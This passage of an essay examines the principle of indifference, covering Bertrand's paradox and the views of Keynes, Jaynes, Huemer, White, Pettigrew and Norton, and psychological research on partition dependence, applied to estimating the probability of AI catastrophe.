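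Length, area and volume are all ordinary ways to describe a cube, and each determines the other two. But treating all lengths as equally likely conflicts with doing the same for areas or volumes, because squaring or cubing a number stretches the upper part of the range more than the lower part. Suppose the edges can be up to 2 centimeters long. If all lengths are equally likely, half the cubes have edges shorter than 1 centimeter. If all volumes are equally likely, the halfway point is 4 cubic centimeters, which corresponds to an edge of about 1.6 centimeters. In *Simplicity and indifference*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz describes the principle of indifference as giving equal probability to propositions that are similar in a certain respect, and says the difficulty is explaining what counts as similarity.

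The French mathematician Joseph Bertrand had published a series of such puzzles in 1889. In the most famous one, you draw an equilateral triangle inside a circle with its corners on the edge, then draw a chord (a straight line joining two points on the circle) at random. How likely is the chord to be longer than a side of the triangle? If you choose the two endpoints at random, the answer is 1/3. If you fix the chord's direction and choose its distance from the center at random, the answer is 1/2. If you choose its midpoint at random from all the points inside the circle, the answer is 1/4.

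Many people have replied that these questions are not well posed, because nobody has said how the cubes are made or how the chord is drawn. Van Fraassen answers that this reply gives up the principle of indifference, whose whole purpose was to supply probabilities when such information was missing. If we must first learn which quantity is evenly distributed, we are relying on that information rather than on indifference.

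Questions about AI often involve quantities of this kind. Suppose we know only that some milestone is between one and ten years away. If we spread the probability evenly over those nine years, the chance that it arrives within two years is one in nine, or about 11 percent. But we could instead spread the probability evenly over the pace of progress. If progress is steady, each year researchers will complete between 10 and 100 percent of the work that remains today. They need a pace of at least 50 percent to finish within two years, which covers 50 of the 90 percentage points, so the chance is about 56 percent. Someone who believed that catastrophe would happen if and only if the milestone came within two years, before safety methods were ready, would put the risk at 11 percent or 56 percent depending on whether they had considered dates or speeds.

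The problem is worse for a level of capability, because it is less clear what the units should be. Suppose we measure a future system by the longest task it can finish, and know only that this lies between 1 hour and 1,024 hours. If every hour in the range is equally likely, the probability that the system can finish tasks longer than 32 hours is about 97 percent. If each of the ten doublings between 1 and 1,024 is equally likely instead, the probability is 50 percent, because 32 is five doublings from 1. Keynes observed that some qualities can be ranked even though it means nothing to say that one value is twice another. We can assign numbers to such qualities in many ways that keep the order, and equal intervals on one scale can be unequal on another. Intelligence is plausibly such a quality, and so is how well an AI system's goals match ours.

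The choice of partition also affects how much we learn from experience. Suppose an urn contains a large number of black and white balls in an unknown proportion, and we draw a hundred white balls in a row. If we began by treating every proportion as equally likely, the probability that the next ball is white is now 101/102. If we began by treating every arrangement of colors as equally likely, so that each ball independently had an even chance of being black or white, the probability is still 1/2. Keynes points out that indifference seems to permit either starting point. With the second, we could learn nothing about the next invention from a run of harmless ones, however long. Anyone who wants to draw comfort from past inventions therefore has to assume something about how the cases are connected, and can't get that assumption from ignorance either.

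Benjamin Eva reports in *Principles of Indifference* that philosophers widely reject the principle of indifference as a rule of ideal rationality because of these paradoxes, despite its intuitive appeal. It still has some defenders, and *Indifference to Anti-Humean Chances* cites Richard Pettigrew as arguing for a strong version. Anyone defending the principle has to explain how to divide up the possibilities before assigning them equal probabilities.

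### Are bloxors greeblic?

Alexander rejects the count of a hundred futures, but he relies on the same principle when he says that a totally uncertain statement deserves 50 percent, which divides the probability equally between "true" and "false". His example is "are bloxors greeblic?", which uses two made-up words. He says that anyone with a different estimate can't claim to be working from radical uncertainty alone and has to present a specific case.

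He doesn't think AI is as mysterious as bloxors. In a later Astral Codex Ten post, *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*, he says that someone with zero knowledge about whether AI could destroy the world should start at 50 percent, and that most people object to this because they know quite a lot. They know that most technologies don't destroy the world, and that AI is more likely to do so than a new way of cracking walnuts.

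The economist William Stanley Jevons used a similar example in the nineteenth century. He gave a probability of one half to "A Platythliptic Coefficient is positive" because, he said, there was no reasonable alternative. Keynes suspected that Jevons was relying on what he knew about the word "positive", and asked whether he would have given the same probability to "A Platythliptic Coefficient is a perfect cube". Keynes also asked whether every statement in Arabic is supposed to have an even chance of being true for people who know no Arabic.

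The rule has some merit when the words really are meaningless. "Greeblic" might mean "not round", in which case the statement is a denial and its opposite is the positive claim. Since you can't tell a statement from its negation, it would be odd to favor either. Alexander gives a version of this defense in his later post. In his example, someone has divided the outcomes of a process that may not be a coin, perhaps a roulette wheel or a presidential election, into two bins and arbitrarily called one "heads" and the other "tails". If you don't know which is which, he says, the probability of heads is 50 percent, as it is for a fair coin.

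That is correct if the labels were equally likely to go on either bin. Let q be the probability that the outcome falls in the first bin. The first bin is "heads" half the time and the second bin is "heads" the other half, so the probability of heads is q/2 + (1 − q)/2, which is 1/2 for any q. But the even chance comes from the random labeling. With AI, we already know which outcome is "catastrophe" and which is "no catastrophe", so we would need to know q itself, and the argument doesn't supply it.

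Another defense of 50 percent is that it is the cautious answer. Suppose we penalize forecasters by the square of the gap between their probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecaster who says 50 percent is penalized 0.25 either way, and every other answer has a larger worst-case penalty. Someone who says 1 percent risks a penalty of about 0.98. This is a decent reason to say 50 percent if you want to limit your worst possible penalty and have nothing else to go on. But the most cautious answer also depends on how many possibilities the question is divided into. If there are three, and we score all three probabilities the same way, it is a third for each.

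The rule fails when several statements can't be true together. Keynes's example was a book whose color you don't know. The rule assigns a probability of one half to "this book is red", and also to "this book is black" and "this book is blue". If the book has only one color, these probabilities should add up to at most 1, but they add up to 1.5. Someone who acted on them would pay 50 cents for a ticket that returns a dollar if the book is red, and 50 cents each for similar tickets on black and blue. They would spend $1.50 and get back at most a dollar.

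Ignorance can't justify giving every statement about AI a probability of 50 percent. AI could kill everyone, AI could leave people alive but permanently powerless, or people could stay in charge for good. At most one of these can happen, so they can't each have a probability of 50 percent. And if "AI causes a catastrophe" and "AI causes a catastrophe before 2050" both get 50 percent, then a catastrophe, if it comes at all, is certain to come before 2050, which ignorance can't justify either.

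Alexander could reply that someone who knows that two statements exclude each other, or that one implies the other, is no longer totally uncertain. Keynes considered this reply and thought it would save the principle but make it useless in practice. We understand nearly every statement we care about well enough to know some others that it excludes. We understand "AI will cause a catastrophe" that well, so the rule for bloxors doesn't apply to it, even as a starting point for someone who hasn't looked at any evidence.

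This weakens Alexander's challenge to Cowen. Alexander is right that radical uncertainty can't justify a low probability and that Cowen needs a separate argument for one. But a 50 percent estimate needs an argument too, so nobody has to start there and argue downward.

### What is left of 1 percent and 50 percent

Norton thinks a probability distribution can't represent complete ignorance. In his view, someone in complete ignorance should have the same degree of belief in every outcome that is neither certain nor impossible. Such a person would be equally unsure about "catastrophe", "catastrophe in 2040" and "no catastrophe". Probabilities can't behave like this because they are additive. If we can properly give some outcomes equal probabilities, we must already know enough to say which way of dividing up the possibilities is right.

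Keynes likewise held that the principle relies on an unstated judgment. When we say that a black ball and a white ball are equally likely to be drawn from an urn, we have already decided that color makes no difference to the draw. But color would matter a great deal if the black balls were iron, the white ones were tin, and we drew them with a magnet. To give "AI progress stalls" the same probability as "AI kills everyone", we would have to judge that none of the known differences between them is relevant to which will happen, and this is a substantial claim about AI.

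None of this shows that 1 percent is too low or that 50 percent is too high. Keynes said that the principle's results are not always wrong, but that it doesn't lead unambiguously to the right procedure. In the cube factory, an inspector might measure a few thousand cubes and find that a quarter of them have edges of at most 1 centimeter. The person who reasoned from the area of a face would then have had the right number, but the reason to believe it would be the inspector's measurements.

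## Is there a correct way to divide the possibilities?

Suppose someone sorts the futures of AI into utopia, stagnation, war, takeover and business as usual, and gives each a probability of 20 percent. The paradoxes of indifference show that equal probabilities can't be right for every list. They might still be right for one list, and several philosophers have tried to explain how to identify it.

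This particular list needs repairs before we can test it. The items overlap, since a war could end in stagnation, a takeover could begin with a war, and some people would call rule by benevolent machines a utopia. There are also gaps, such as a human dictatorship that AI makes permanent. We could turn the list into a partition by adding a cell for everything else and deciding which label wins when two of them fit. (The new cell already lowers each share from 20 percent to about 17.)

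Even then, the labels describe different kinds of things. "War" refers to a kind of event, "takeover" to who is in control, "stagnation" to a rate of progress, and "utopia" to how good life is. Some also require more than others. One war is enough for "war", but "business as usual" requires work, politics, economic growth and the balance of military power all to stay roughly as they are. If there were ten such conditions, each with an independent 90 percent chance of holding, the chance that all ten held would be only 35 percent.

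Scott Alexander objected that the items on the starship list weren't equally specific, which suggests dividing the future into items that are. But we can't compare the specificity of "war" and "utopia", because we have no measure of how much of the future each one covers. Specificity is also a poor guide to probability by itself. "Business as usual" may be the most specific item on the list, yet anyone who believes in inertia will think it one of the most likely.

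### Keynes: alternatives that don't split

Keynes attacked the principle of indifference but also tried to rescue it. He noticed that the paradoxes arise when one alternative can be divided into more, or indefinitely many more, alternatives of the same sort than another can. In *A Treatise on Probability*, he therefore rules out applying the principle to a pair of alternatives if we know that either can be split into two possible and incompatible alternatives "of the same form as the original pair".

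The restriction handles Keynes's own examples well. "This book is red" and "this book is not red" fail the test because "not red" includes "black" and "blue", which are also colors. "He lives in the British Isles" fails because the British Isles can be divided into Great Britain and Ireland. But if we define "country" so that no country can contain two others, Keynes allows that a person may be as likely to live in one country as in another, given suitable background knowledge.

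The last example also shows a weakness in the rule. France doesn't split into smaller countries, but it does split into smaller regions, so whether an alternative is divisible depends on the word we use for it. "Takeover" splits into takeover by an American system and takeover by a Chinese one. To get around this, someone could define five "scenario types", stipulate that no type contains another, and claim that the list now satisfies the rule.

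Keynes can reply that indivisibility is only one of his conditions. He also requires our relevant evidence to be symmetrical, so that for anything relevant we know about one alternative, we know something corresponding about the other. The five-item list fails this condition whatever we call its items, because we know of thousands of wars and of no takeover by machines.

Keynes admits that under this restriction the principle often gives no number at all, because no finite amount of splitting leads to indivisible alternatives. He says this happens whenever we weigh a proposition against its negation, which includes "catastrophe" against "no catastrophe". So Keynes, who named the principle, would have rejected both the 50 percent starting point and the five equal shares.

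Less obviously, the rule that removes the paradoxes also stops us from learning from experience. Suppose an urn holds four balls, each black or white. Keynes treats the sixteen possible arrangements as equally likely, rather than the possible proportions of black balls, because half of the balls can be black in six ways and a quarter of them in only four. If we start from this assumption with a large urn, drawing a hundred white balls in a row gives us no evidence about the color of the next one.

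### Jaynes: answers that survive a change of viewpoint

In *The Well-Posed Problem* (1973), E. T. Jaynes points out that Bertrand's question about chords doesn't specify the circle's size, position or orientation. He argues that the answer therefore shouldn't depend on them, and should stay the same when we enlarge, move or turn the circle.

To see how this works, picture long straws scattered over a floor, with a circle drawn on it. A straw makes a chord longer than the side of Bertrand's triangle if it passes within half a radius of the center. Each of Bertrand's three answers amounts to a hypothesis about how the straws lie:

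- Suppose the two points where a straw crosses the circle are random. The chance that it passes within distance r of the center of a circle of radius R is then (2/π) × arcsin(r/R), which is 1/3 when r is R/2. But if we draw a circle half as large around the same center, the chance for the straws that cross it is arcsin(1/4)/arcsin(1/2), or about 48 percent. The answer depends on the circle's size.
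- Suppose the chord's midpoint is equally likely to be anywhere inside the circle. The answer is 1/4 for every circle around the same center, but close to 1/2 for a tiny circle drawn well away from it. The answer depends on the circle's position.
- Suppose every direction and every distance from the center is equally likely. The answer is 1/2 for the original circle and for any circle we draw inside it.

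Only the last hypothesis passes, so Jaynes concludes that the answer is 1/2. He also reports that he confirmed this by tossing straws onto a circle on the floor.

In *Failure and Uses of Jaynes' Principle of Transformation Groups* (2015), Alon Drory argues that Jaynes's symmetries don't lead to a single answer, although until recently even Jaynes's critics mostly agreed that they do. How we apply the symmetries depends on how we imagine someone producing the chords, and the same symmetries can yield any of Bertrand's three answers if we choose a suitable process. For example, someone who marks two random points on the rim of a hoop will mark them in the same way wherever the hoop lies, so we learn nothing about how straws fall on a floor by moving it. Drory also describes a simple experiment that supports a symmetry argument but gives a different answer from Jaynes's. The method is still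 useful once we know how the chords are produced, which is the information we were missing.

In *Bertrand's Paradox and the Principle of Indifference*, Nicholas Shackel argues that there are exactly two ways to resolve the paradox. You can say that Bertrand treated several questions as one, each with its own answer, or you can show that his question has a single answer, as Jaynes tried to do. Shackel rejects the first approach outright, and van Fraassen's reply to people who call the question badly posed also counts against it. Shackel concedes that the second approach may be impossible to refute conclusively, but he sees no reason to expect it to succeed.

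Bertrand's paradox is still debated. In 2014, Diederik Aerts and Massimiliano Sassoli de Bianchi proposed treating the ways of selecting a chord, rather than the chords themselves, as equally likely, and averaging the results. Shackel examined their work in a 2024 book, and *Invariant universal averages and Bertrand's paradox* (2026) replies from their side. Even if the proposal works for chords, it would be hard to apply to AI. We would have to average over different lists of possible futures, and because these lists can give catastrophe any share between 0 and 1, the average would depend on how much weight each list gets.

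Jaynes's test does not support the five equal shares. Turning a circle leaves the question about its chords unchanged, but swapping "takeover" with "stagnation" changes the question, because you know different things about the two.

The method does somewhat better with quantities such as the time until a milestone. If we know so little that it makes no difference whether the figures are in months or in decades, every doubling of the time should be equally likely. There are four doublings between 1 and 16 years, so the chance that the milestone comes within two years would be 25 percent. But the method can't supply the limits of 1 and 16 years, and without limits there are infinitely many doublings, whose equal probabilities can't add up to 1. The assumption of ignorance also fails for forecasters who have studied AI at all, because they know enough for the unit to make a difference.

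### Huemer: start with what explains the rest

Michael Huemer proposes a different test in *Explanationist Aid for the Theory of Inductive Logic*. When two ways of dividing the possibilities conflict, he argues, we should assign equal probabilities to the possibilities in the division that is more basic in the order of explanation. In that order, causes come before their effects, parts before wholes, and earlier events before later ones.

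In one of Huemer's examples, someone drew a marble from a bag containing only red, blue or green marbles, then turned a lamp on if the marble was red, or off if it was blue or green. The probability that the lamp is on is 1/2 if we divide the possibilities into "on" and "off", but 1/3 if we divide them by color. Almost everyone prefers 1/3, and Huemer's rule explains why. The marble determines the state of the lamp, so we should divide the possibilities by color.

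Huemer applies the same reasoning to a drive of 100 miles that took between one and two hours. If all durations are equally likely, the chance that it took at most an hour and a half is 1/2. If all speeds between 50 and 100 miles per hour are equally likely, the chance is 2/3. Huemer chooses 2/3 because the driver's speed causes the trip's duration.

The rule also avoids the learning problem. Huemer supposes that a little-understood physical process produces either A or B each time, with a fixed chance of A. This chance helps to explain the results, so under the rule we should spread our probability evenly over its possible values, rather than over the possible sequences of results. After i A's in a row, the probability of another is (i + 1)/(i + 2), so after 98 A's the next result is 99 percent likely to be A.

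But this answer depends on a disputed view in metaphysics. If laws of nature govern events, chances are more basic than results, and we can learn from experience. On the view associated with David Hume, laws only summarize what happens, so the individual results are basic. Under Huemer's rule, we should then treat every sequence of results as equally likely, which means we can't learn from experience. Huemer takes this as a reason to reject Hume's view, though a follower of Hume could reject the rule instead.

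The answer also depends on how many basic alternatives we list. Huemer worries that his formula can never confirm a strict law, under which A *must* happen, so he considers giving half of the initial probability to the hypothesis that the process is deterministic. A single A then makes another A 83 percent likely, up from 67 percent, which he calls scarcely believable. One of his suggested corrections adds a third basic alternative, that no law governs the process. If the three alternatives get equal shares and A has an even chance when there is no law, the figure becomes 72 percent.

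Huemer acknowledges that we often don't know which level is most basic. He suggests using the most basic level we are aware of and revising our probabilities when we discover a deeper one. Where people disagree about what exists at that level, he suggests moving to a more abstract question that they can all accept. Sometimes neither way of dividing the possibilities is more basic, and he allows that the probability may then be indeterminate.

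For AI, the rule counts against giving the five outcomes equal weight. Takeover, stagnation and the rest are like the lamp, because they result from earlier facts, such as how hard capable systems are to control, how fast they improve, and how companies and governments respond. If we have to assign equal weights, we should assign them to the possibilities for those earlier facts.

That wouldn't give us a number either. Suppose, to keep things simple, that takeover happens exactly when control is hard and developers are careless, and that the two are independent. If each has an even chance, takeover has a probability of 25 percent. But if we put the difficulty of control on a ten-point scale, treat the ten levels as equally likely and count only the top three as hard, the probability falls to 15 percent. Nobody knows which scale is right, or whether difficulty and carelessness belong at the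 basic level in the first place. (People who disagree about whether AI systems will scheme against their developers have run into Huemer's rule too.)

### White: equal evidence, equal credence

The philosopher Roger White argues that the paradoxes don't refute the principle of indifference. In his version of the principle, you should have equal credence in two claims if your evidence supports them equally. White shows that we can produce the contradiction without mentioning credence.

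Take the factory cubes with edges of up to 2 centimeters. Call a cube short if its edge is at most 1 centimeter, and long otherwise. Now sort the same cubes by face area into four bands, each 1 square centimeter wide. The short cubes are exactly those in the lowest band, and the long ones are those in the top three. Suppose our evidence supports short and long equally, and also supports each of the four bands equally. Then:

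1. The evidence supports the lowest band as much as the top three bands together, because these are the short and long cubes under other names.
2. It also supports the lowest band as much as the second band.
3. So it supports the second band alone as much as the top three bands together.

This is absurd, because the top three bands include the second band and two others that are also possible. Since none of the steps uses the principle of indifference, White concludes that we were wrong about the evidence. The evidence can't support short and long equally while also supporting the four bands equally, however natural both judgments seem.

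This is a good defense of the principle, but it greatly limits the principle's use. We can apply it only once we know that the evidence is balanced, and White's argument shows that we can easily be wrong about that. *Indifference to Anti-Humean Chances* therefore groups White with Keynes as a defender of a weak version of the principle, which doesn't assume that all possibilities are balanced whenever evidence is missing.

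White's opponents can also say that he overlooks cases where the evidence favors neither possibility but isn't exactly balanced either. Suppose you can't say whether your evidence favors takeover or stagnation. Then you learn that a large chip factory will open a month early, which slightly favors takeover. If your evidence had been exactly balanced before, it would now favor takeover. But most people still couldn't say which possibility their evidence favors. So their evidence wasn't exactly balanced to begin with, and White's principle doesn't tell them to have equal credences.

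White's more direct argument for the principle uses a coin. Suppose you have no more reason to believe that there will be a catastrophe than that there won't. A friend who knows the answer takes a fair coin, writes the true statement on the heads side and the false one on the tails side, and covers the heads and tails markings. The coin lands with "catastrophe" facing up. Seeing this seems to give you no evidence about whether there will be a catastrophe or whether the coin landed heads. But you now know that there will be a catastrophe if and only if it landed heads, so your credences in the two must match. Since your credence in heads was 1/2, your credence in catastrophe must have been 1/2 all along.

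The argument wrongly assumes that seeing the word "catastrophe" tells you nothing about whether the coin landed heads. If your credence in catastrophe was 33 percent, you thought that the friend had probably written "catastrophe" on the tails side, so when that word comes up, you should suspect that the coin landed tails. The probability that the coin lands heads and shows "catastrophe" is 0.33 × 0.5, or 0.165, and the probability that it shows "catastrophe" at all is 0.5, so your credence in heads should drop to 33 percent. It then matches your credence in catastrophe, which hasn't changed. The argument works only for someone whose credence in catastrophe was 50 percent to begin with.

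*The Principles of Probability* (2025) points out that the standard mathematics of probability has no rigorous statement of the weak principle, and so can't separate valid uses from invalid ones. It states the principle more precisely in a system of inductive logic, by generalizing a rule about deductive arguments. Roughly, an argument should keep its strength if we swap two names everywhere, including in the premises. Swapping the names of two identical balls in an urn leaves our premises unchanged, but if we swap "takeover" and "stagnation" throughout what we know about AI and economic history, much of it becomes false.

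Sebastian Liu's *How to be indifferent* treats the problem of multiple partitions as part of a broader dispute among philosophers over whether the same evidence can ever allow more than one rational credence. Liu offers each side a defense of the principle of indifference, modeled on that side's general view of evidence. Neither defense would justify inferring a low risk from a long list of possible futures. If several credences are rational, the 1 percent from a hundred-item list is no better supported than the 50 percent from a two-item list. If only one is rational, counting the items doesn't tell us which one.

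### Pettigrew: avoiding the worst mistake

In *Précis of Accuracy and the Laws of Credence*, Richard Pettigrew (2018) defends the stronger principle that someone with no evidence should give equal credence to every possibility they recognize. He starts from the idea that credences are better the closer they are to the truth. He measures their distance from the truth with the same squared penalty as in the cautious defense of 50 percent, added up over all the possibilities, and assumes that someone without evidence should minimize the worst possible total.

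Pettigrew later restated the argument using weaker assumptions about the measure. In this version, equal credences get the same penalty whichever possibility is true. Someone who holds equal credences also expects them to be more accurate than any alternative, so an alternative's penalty, averaged over all the possibilities with equal weights, is higher. The alternative's penalty must then be higher for at least one possibility, so its worst case is worse than that of equal credences.

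But an average over all the possibilities requires a list of them. Suppose one person gives takeover 50 percent and divides the rest equally among utopia, stagnation, war and business as usual, while another gives each of the five 20 percent. The table shows the largest penalty each person risks when we score them on a two-item list (takeover or no takeover) and on the five-item list.

| Credences | Worst penalty, two items | Worst penalty, five items |
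|---|---|---|
| Takeover 50%, the others 12.5% each | 0.50 | 1.06 |
| All five 20% | 1.28 | 0.80 |

For example, if takeover happens, the second person's penalty on the short list is (1 − 0.2)² + (0 − 0.8)² = 1.28. Each person has the safest credences on one list and does badly on the other, so minimizing the worst penalty doesn't determine which list to use.

Pettigrew could reply that we should score a person on everything they have an opinion about, including combinations such as "war or stagnation", instead of choosing a convenient list. This fixes the list for each person, but the list then depends on which distinctions that person happens to draw. Someone who reads a novel and starts to distinguish two kinds of utopia now recognizes six possibilities instead of five. Their credence in takeover has to fall from 20 percent to about 17 percent, although they have learned nothing about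 takeover.

The rule of avoiding the worst case is also hard to accept. Pettigrew calls it an extreme sort of risk aversion, and says he defends indifference with more hesitation than the other laws in his book. He points out that someone who always followed the rule would turn down a bet that pays £1 billion if the sun rises tomorrow and costs £1 if it doesn't. Myrvold (2017), in *Learning is a Risky Business*, objects that the resulting credences make it impossible to learn from experience. If the possibilities are complete sequences of results, equal credence in each is the distribution that Keynes chose for the urn. Anyone who thinks we should be able to learn from experience therefore has a reason to reject the rule.

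Giving each possibility an equal probability can affect our decisions as well as our beliefs. *Decisions under Ignorance* (2023) gives an example with two options and two possible states of the world. The first option is worth 8 in the first state and 2 in the second, and the second option is worth 1 and 7. With equal probabilities, the first option averages 5 and the second averages 4. But if we split the second state into two duplicates with the same outcomes, the averages become (8 + 2 + 2)/3 = 4 and (1 + 7 + 7)/3 = 5, so the second option is better. If the options were to develop AI quickly or slowly, our choice could depend on whether we had written the second state down once or twice. Johan Gustafsson, who gives the example, keeps using equal probabilities. According to Schwarz, he answers that one description of the states is privileged. For AI, we would still need a way to find that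 description.

### Norton: keep the indifference, drop the probabilities

Norton accepts the reasoning that leads to the paradoxes and concludes from it that no probability distribution can represent complete ignorance. On the two-item list, we should be as confident of catastrophe as of no catastrophe. On a list with 99 harmless futures, we should be as confident of catastrophe as of each harmless future. So we should be as confident of one harmless future as of all 99 together.

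He reaches the same result by requiring that complete ignorance stay the same under certain redescriptions. If we know nothing about the cubes in the factory, we should be as confident that a cube's edge is in the lower half of its range as that its volume is in the lower half of its range. The lower half of the volumes includes every edge up to about 1.6 centimeters, so we should be as confident that the edge is at most 1 centimeter as that it is at most 1.6. Repeating the step raises the upper limit to 1.85 and beyond.

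Norton also objects that probabilities don't distinguish between having no evidence about something and having evidence against it. An astronomer who has tracked an asteroid for months might give it a 1 percent chance of hitting the Earth because the measurements point to a miss. Someone who lists a hundred AI futures, one of them catastrophic, and gives each the same probability also gets 1 percent for catastrophe, but hasn't measured anything. If both report only the number, we can't tell which one is based on measurements, and it is easy to mistake the second for evidence that catastrophe is unlikely.

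Someone who adopts Norton's view of the five-item list would not give takeover 20 percent, or any other percentage, until they had evidence about it. Huemer objects that evidence could then never lead to a probability. The probability of a hypothesis given some evidence is the probability of both together divided by the probability of the evidence, so if those two probabilities have no values beforehand, no amount of evidence will give the hypothesis one. Norton can answer that this assumes beliefs must obey the rules of probability from the start, which he denies. Even if Huemer is right that we need initial probabilities, it doesn't follow that we should get them by dividing a list equally.

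Benétreau-Dupin (2014), in *The Bayesian Who Knew Too Much*, looks for a compromise that represents a person's ignorance with a family of probability functions. This captures most of what Norton wants, but it requires changing or dropping his condition that complete ignorance should look the same when we replace every claim with its negation.

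## Do people's probabilities change when the same outcomes are divided differently?

People could lean toward giving the futures they think of equal probabilities without having heard of the principle of indifference, though hardly anyone who thinks an AI catastrophe is unlikely has explicitly listed futures and assigned probabilities this way. If people do lean toward equal probabilities, imagining harmless futures will make catastrophe seem a little less likely to them, and listing ways that AI could kill everyone will make it seem a little more likely, even if they have learned nothing about AI.

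People's probability estimates shift toward an equal split among the outcomes a question lists, or among those they happen to think of. Psychologists call this partition dependence. The evidence comes mostly from questions about cars, weather, sports and stocks, where researchers can change the list of outcomes without changing the facts.

### Missing branches

Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault trees*, studied diagrams that sort the possible causes of a failure into branches. They showed experienced mechanics a tree of reasons why a car might not start. Its seven main branches included the battery, the ignition, the fuel system, vandalism and "all other problems". The mechanics imagined 100 cars that wouldn't start and estimated how many belonged to each branch. Another group of mechanics did the same with a tree that lacked three of the branches.

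Removing a branch from a diagram doesn't stop cars from failing for that reason. Suppose the mechanics with the full tree put 40 of the 100 failures in the three branches the other group couldn't see. The other group should then have put 40 extra failures under "all other problems". That group raised the category by only about half as much as it should have, and put the rest in the branches still on the diagram. People who weren't mechanics did worse.

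The researchers also found that people judged a branch to be more important when it was presented as two branches. Adding detail to the tree made little difference, so people seem to respond more to the number of branches than to the amount of text under them.

A list of AI futures that ends with "anything else" has the same weakness as the shortened tree. If all the futures it names are harmless, readers will probably assign too little probability to catastrophes, which they would have to think of themselves.

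This may happen because people fail to think of the missing causes, or because they are unsure what "all other problems" is supposed to include. They may also trust whoever drew the diagram to have included everything important, which would be fairly sensible. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tried to separate these explanations by giving people more and less credible cover stories and by recording which causes people could think of on their own.

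Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, found that people's probabilities were biased toward equal shares, and that forgetfulness, unclear categories and a wish to please the experimenter could not fully explain this. They argue that people typically start by giving every listed event the same probability, then adjust too little for what they know.

### Unpacking an event

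In *Support Theory* (1994), Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler offer a different account, based on evidence rather than counting. They propose that people assign probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. Each description has some support, roughly the strength of the evidence it brings to mind. The judged probability of a claim is its support divided by the total support for the claim and its alternative.

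Unpacking an event means describing it by listing particular ways it could happen. "Death in an accident" covers the same deaths as "death in a car crash, by drowning, by electrocution or in any other accident", but the longer description reminds people of accidents they might have overlooked. Suppose someone gives "catastrophe" 3 units of support and "no catastrophe" 7, and so judges catastrophe to be 30 percent likely. If we unpack catastrophe into "AI systems take over" and "any other AI disaster", and each gets 2 units, the judgment rises to 4/11, or about 36 percent. If we unpack the harmless side instead and its support grows from 7 to 9, the judgment falls to 25 percent.

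Tversky and Koehler's experiments confirmed that people's separate judgments add up to about 100 percent when there are only two possibilities, but tend to add up to more than 100 when there are more. The excess is larger when people judge probabilities than when they judge frequencies, such as how many people out of a hundred will die in a certain way.

Unpacking also affects medical judgments. In *Medicine in words and numbers*, participants read three case descriptions and estimated how likely each possible diagnosis was. One group saw two named diagnoses and a single "other" option, while another group saw the same two diagnoses and a list of what "other" might include. In all three cases, the listed diagnoses received a higher total than "other" did alone, and it made no difference whether people answered in words or numbers.

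People can also be willing to pay more for insurance when its description lists specific causes. Suleymanov (2025), in *Entropy Regularized Belief Reporting*, describes an experiment in which many people offered more for insurance covering hospitalization for "any disease or accident" than for "any reason". The "any reason" policy covered everything the other policy did.

But unpacking doesn't always raise the judged probability. Steven Sloman and colleagues found in 2004 that it fell when they unpacked death from disease into an unlikely cause and a remainder. *Quantum Probability Explanations for Probability Judgment 'Errors'* (2009) describes the unlikely cause as pneumonia and the remainder as diabetes, cirrhosis and other diseases. Laura Macchi and colleagues had reported similar underestimates in 1999. A plausible explanation is that people think about the weak example they have just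 read and forget the strong ones they would have thought of unprompted. If so, "AI wipes us out with an army of humanoid robots, or in some other way" could seem less likely than "AI wipes us out".

These exceptions are easier to explain if people weigh the evidence for each description than if they only count the items, because a list of weak examples may bring to mind less evidence than the general word alone. To show that people also count, researchers needed a way to change the number of outcomes without bringing new possibilities to mind.

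### Two outcomes or seven

For *Partition Priming in Judgment Under Uncertainty* (2003), Craig Fox and Yuval Rottenstreich asked some people for the probability that "Sunday will be hotter than any other day next week", and others for the probability that "the hottest day of the week will be Sunday". Leaving aside ties, these are the same event. But the first wording makes it natural to think of two outcomes, Sunday being hottest or not, and splitting the probability equally gives each 1/2. The second makes it natural to think of seven outcomes, one for each day, and an equal split gives each 1/7.

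People who read the two-outcome wording gave higher probabilities. In this part of the study, 94 people answered three such questions, about the weather, women's lacrosse and the stock market. When the wording suggested many outcomes, 49 percent of the answers matched an equal share of the longer list and 8 percent were one half. With the two-outcome wording, 19 percent matched an equal share of the longer list and another 19 percent were one half.

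Fox and Rottenstreich also asked whether the hottest day would fall on a weekday, to address the objection that "the hottest day will be Sunday" simply sounds less likely, whatever the number of days. Weekdays make up five of the seven outcomes, so the seven-outcome wording should now raise the answers. The average was 72 percent with that wording and 61 percent with the two-outcome wording.

The effect persisted when people had relevant information. In another experiment, they read part of a recommendation letter that described a job applicant as cheerful, bright and hardworking but somewhat set in her ways, and they learned that the company would make offers to 10 of 100 applicants. The median estimate of her chances was 40 percent with the two-outcome wording and 23 percent with the other wording.

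In a final experiment, instead of giving a number, people chose between $10 for certain and $50 if a particular company's stock rose by more than any other in the Dow Jones index. With the two-outcome wording, 23 percent took the gamble, compared with 11 percent with the wording that suggested 30 outcomes. The difference was only just statistically significant, and only on a test that looks for an effect in one direction.

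People may fall back on a list of two outcomes when they have no better idea. Fox and Levav, in *Partition–Edit–Count*, cite a study in which college students answered unfamiliar questions, such as their chance of getting cancer by the age of 40. Many said 50 percent, reasoning that it would either happen or not. Alexander recommends the same answer for "are bloxors greeblic?", but that question uses made-up words, whereas the students knew what cancer was.

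People also count the remaining possibilities after receiving new information. In a game that Fox and Levav devised, the experimenter shuffled five cards, one of them an ace, dealt two to the participant and kept three. The chance that the experimenter held the ace was 3/5. He then looked at his cards and turned up two that weren't the ace. He could do this wherever the ace was, so the chance remained 3/5. But the median answer fell to 1/3, because three cards were still face down and he held one of them. When he turned up only one card, he held two of the four still face down, and the median answer was 1/2.

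In a follow-up, the experimenter either turned the two cards over or pointed to them and said that neither was the ace. The information was the same, but 26 percent of people gave the right answer when he pointed, compared with 8 percent when he turned the cards over. People seem to find it easier to avoid crossing off a possibility when its card hasn't been turned over.

A finer list of outcomes can also help people. Fox and Levav asked business students to imagine sitting next to a manager from one of three companies. One company had two strong managers, another had one strong and one weak, and the third had two weak ones. They then asked how likely it was that the manager's colleague was strong, given that the manager was strong. The answer is 2/3, because two of the three strong managers have a strong colleague. When the question directed attention to the three companies, 9 percent got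 it right and 64 percent said 1/2. When it directed attention to the six managers, 43 percent got it right.

The finer list works here because the story more or less guarantees that you are equally likely to sit next to any of the six managers.

### How strong is the pull?

The simplest formula for partition dependence treats a person's answer as a weighted average:
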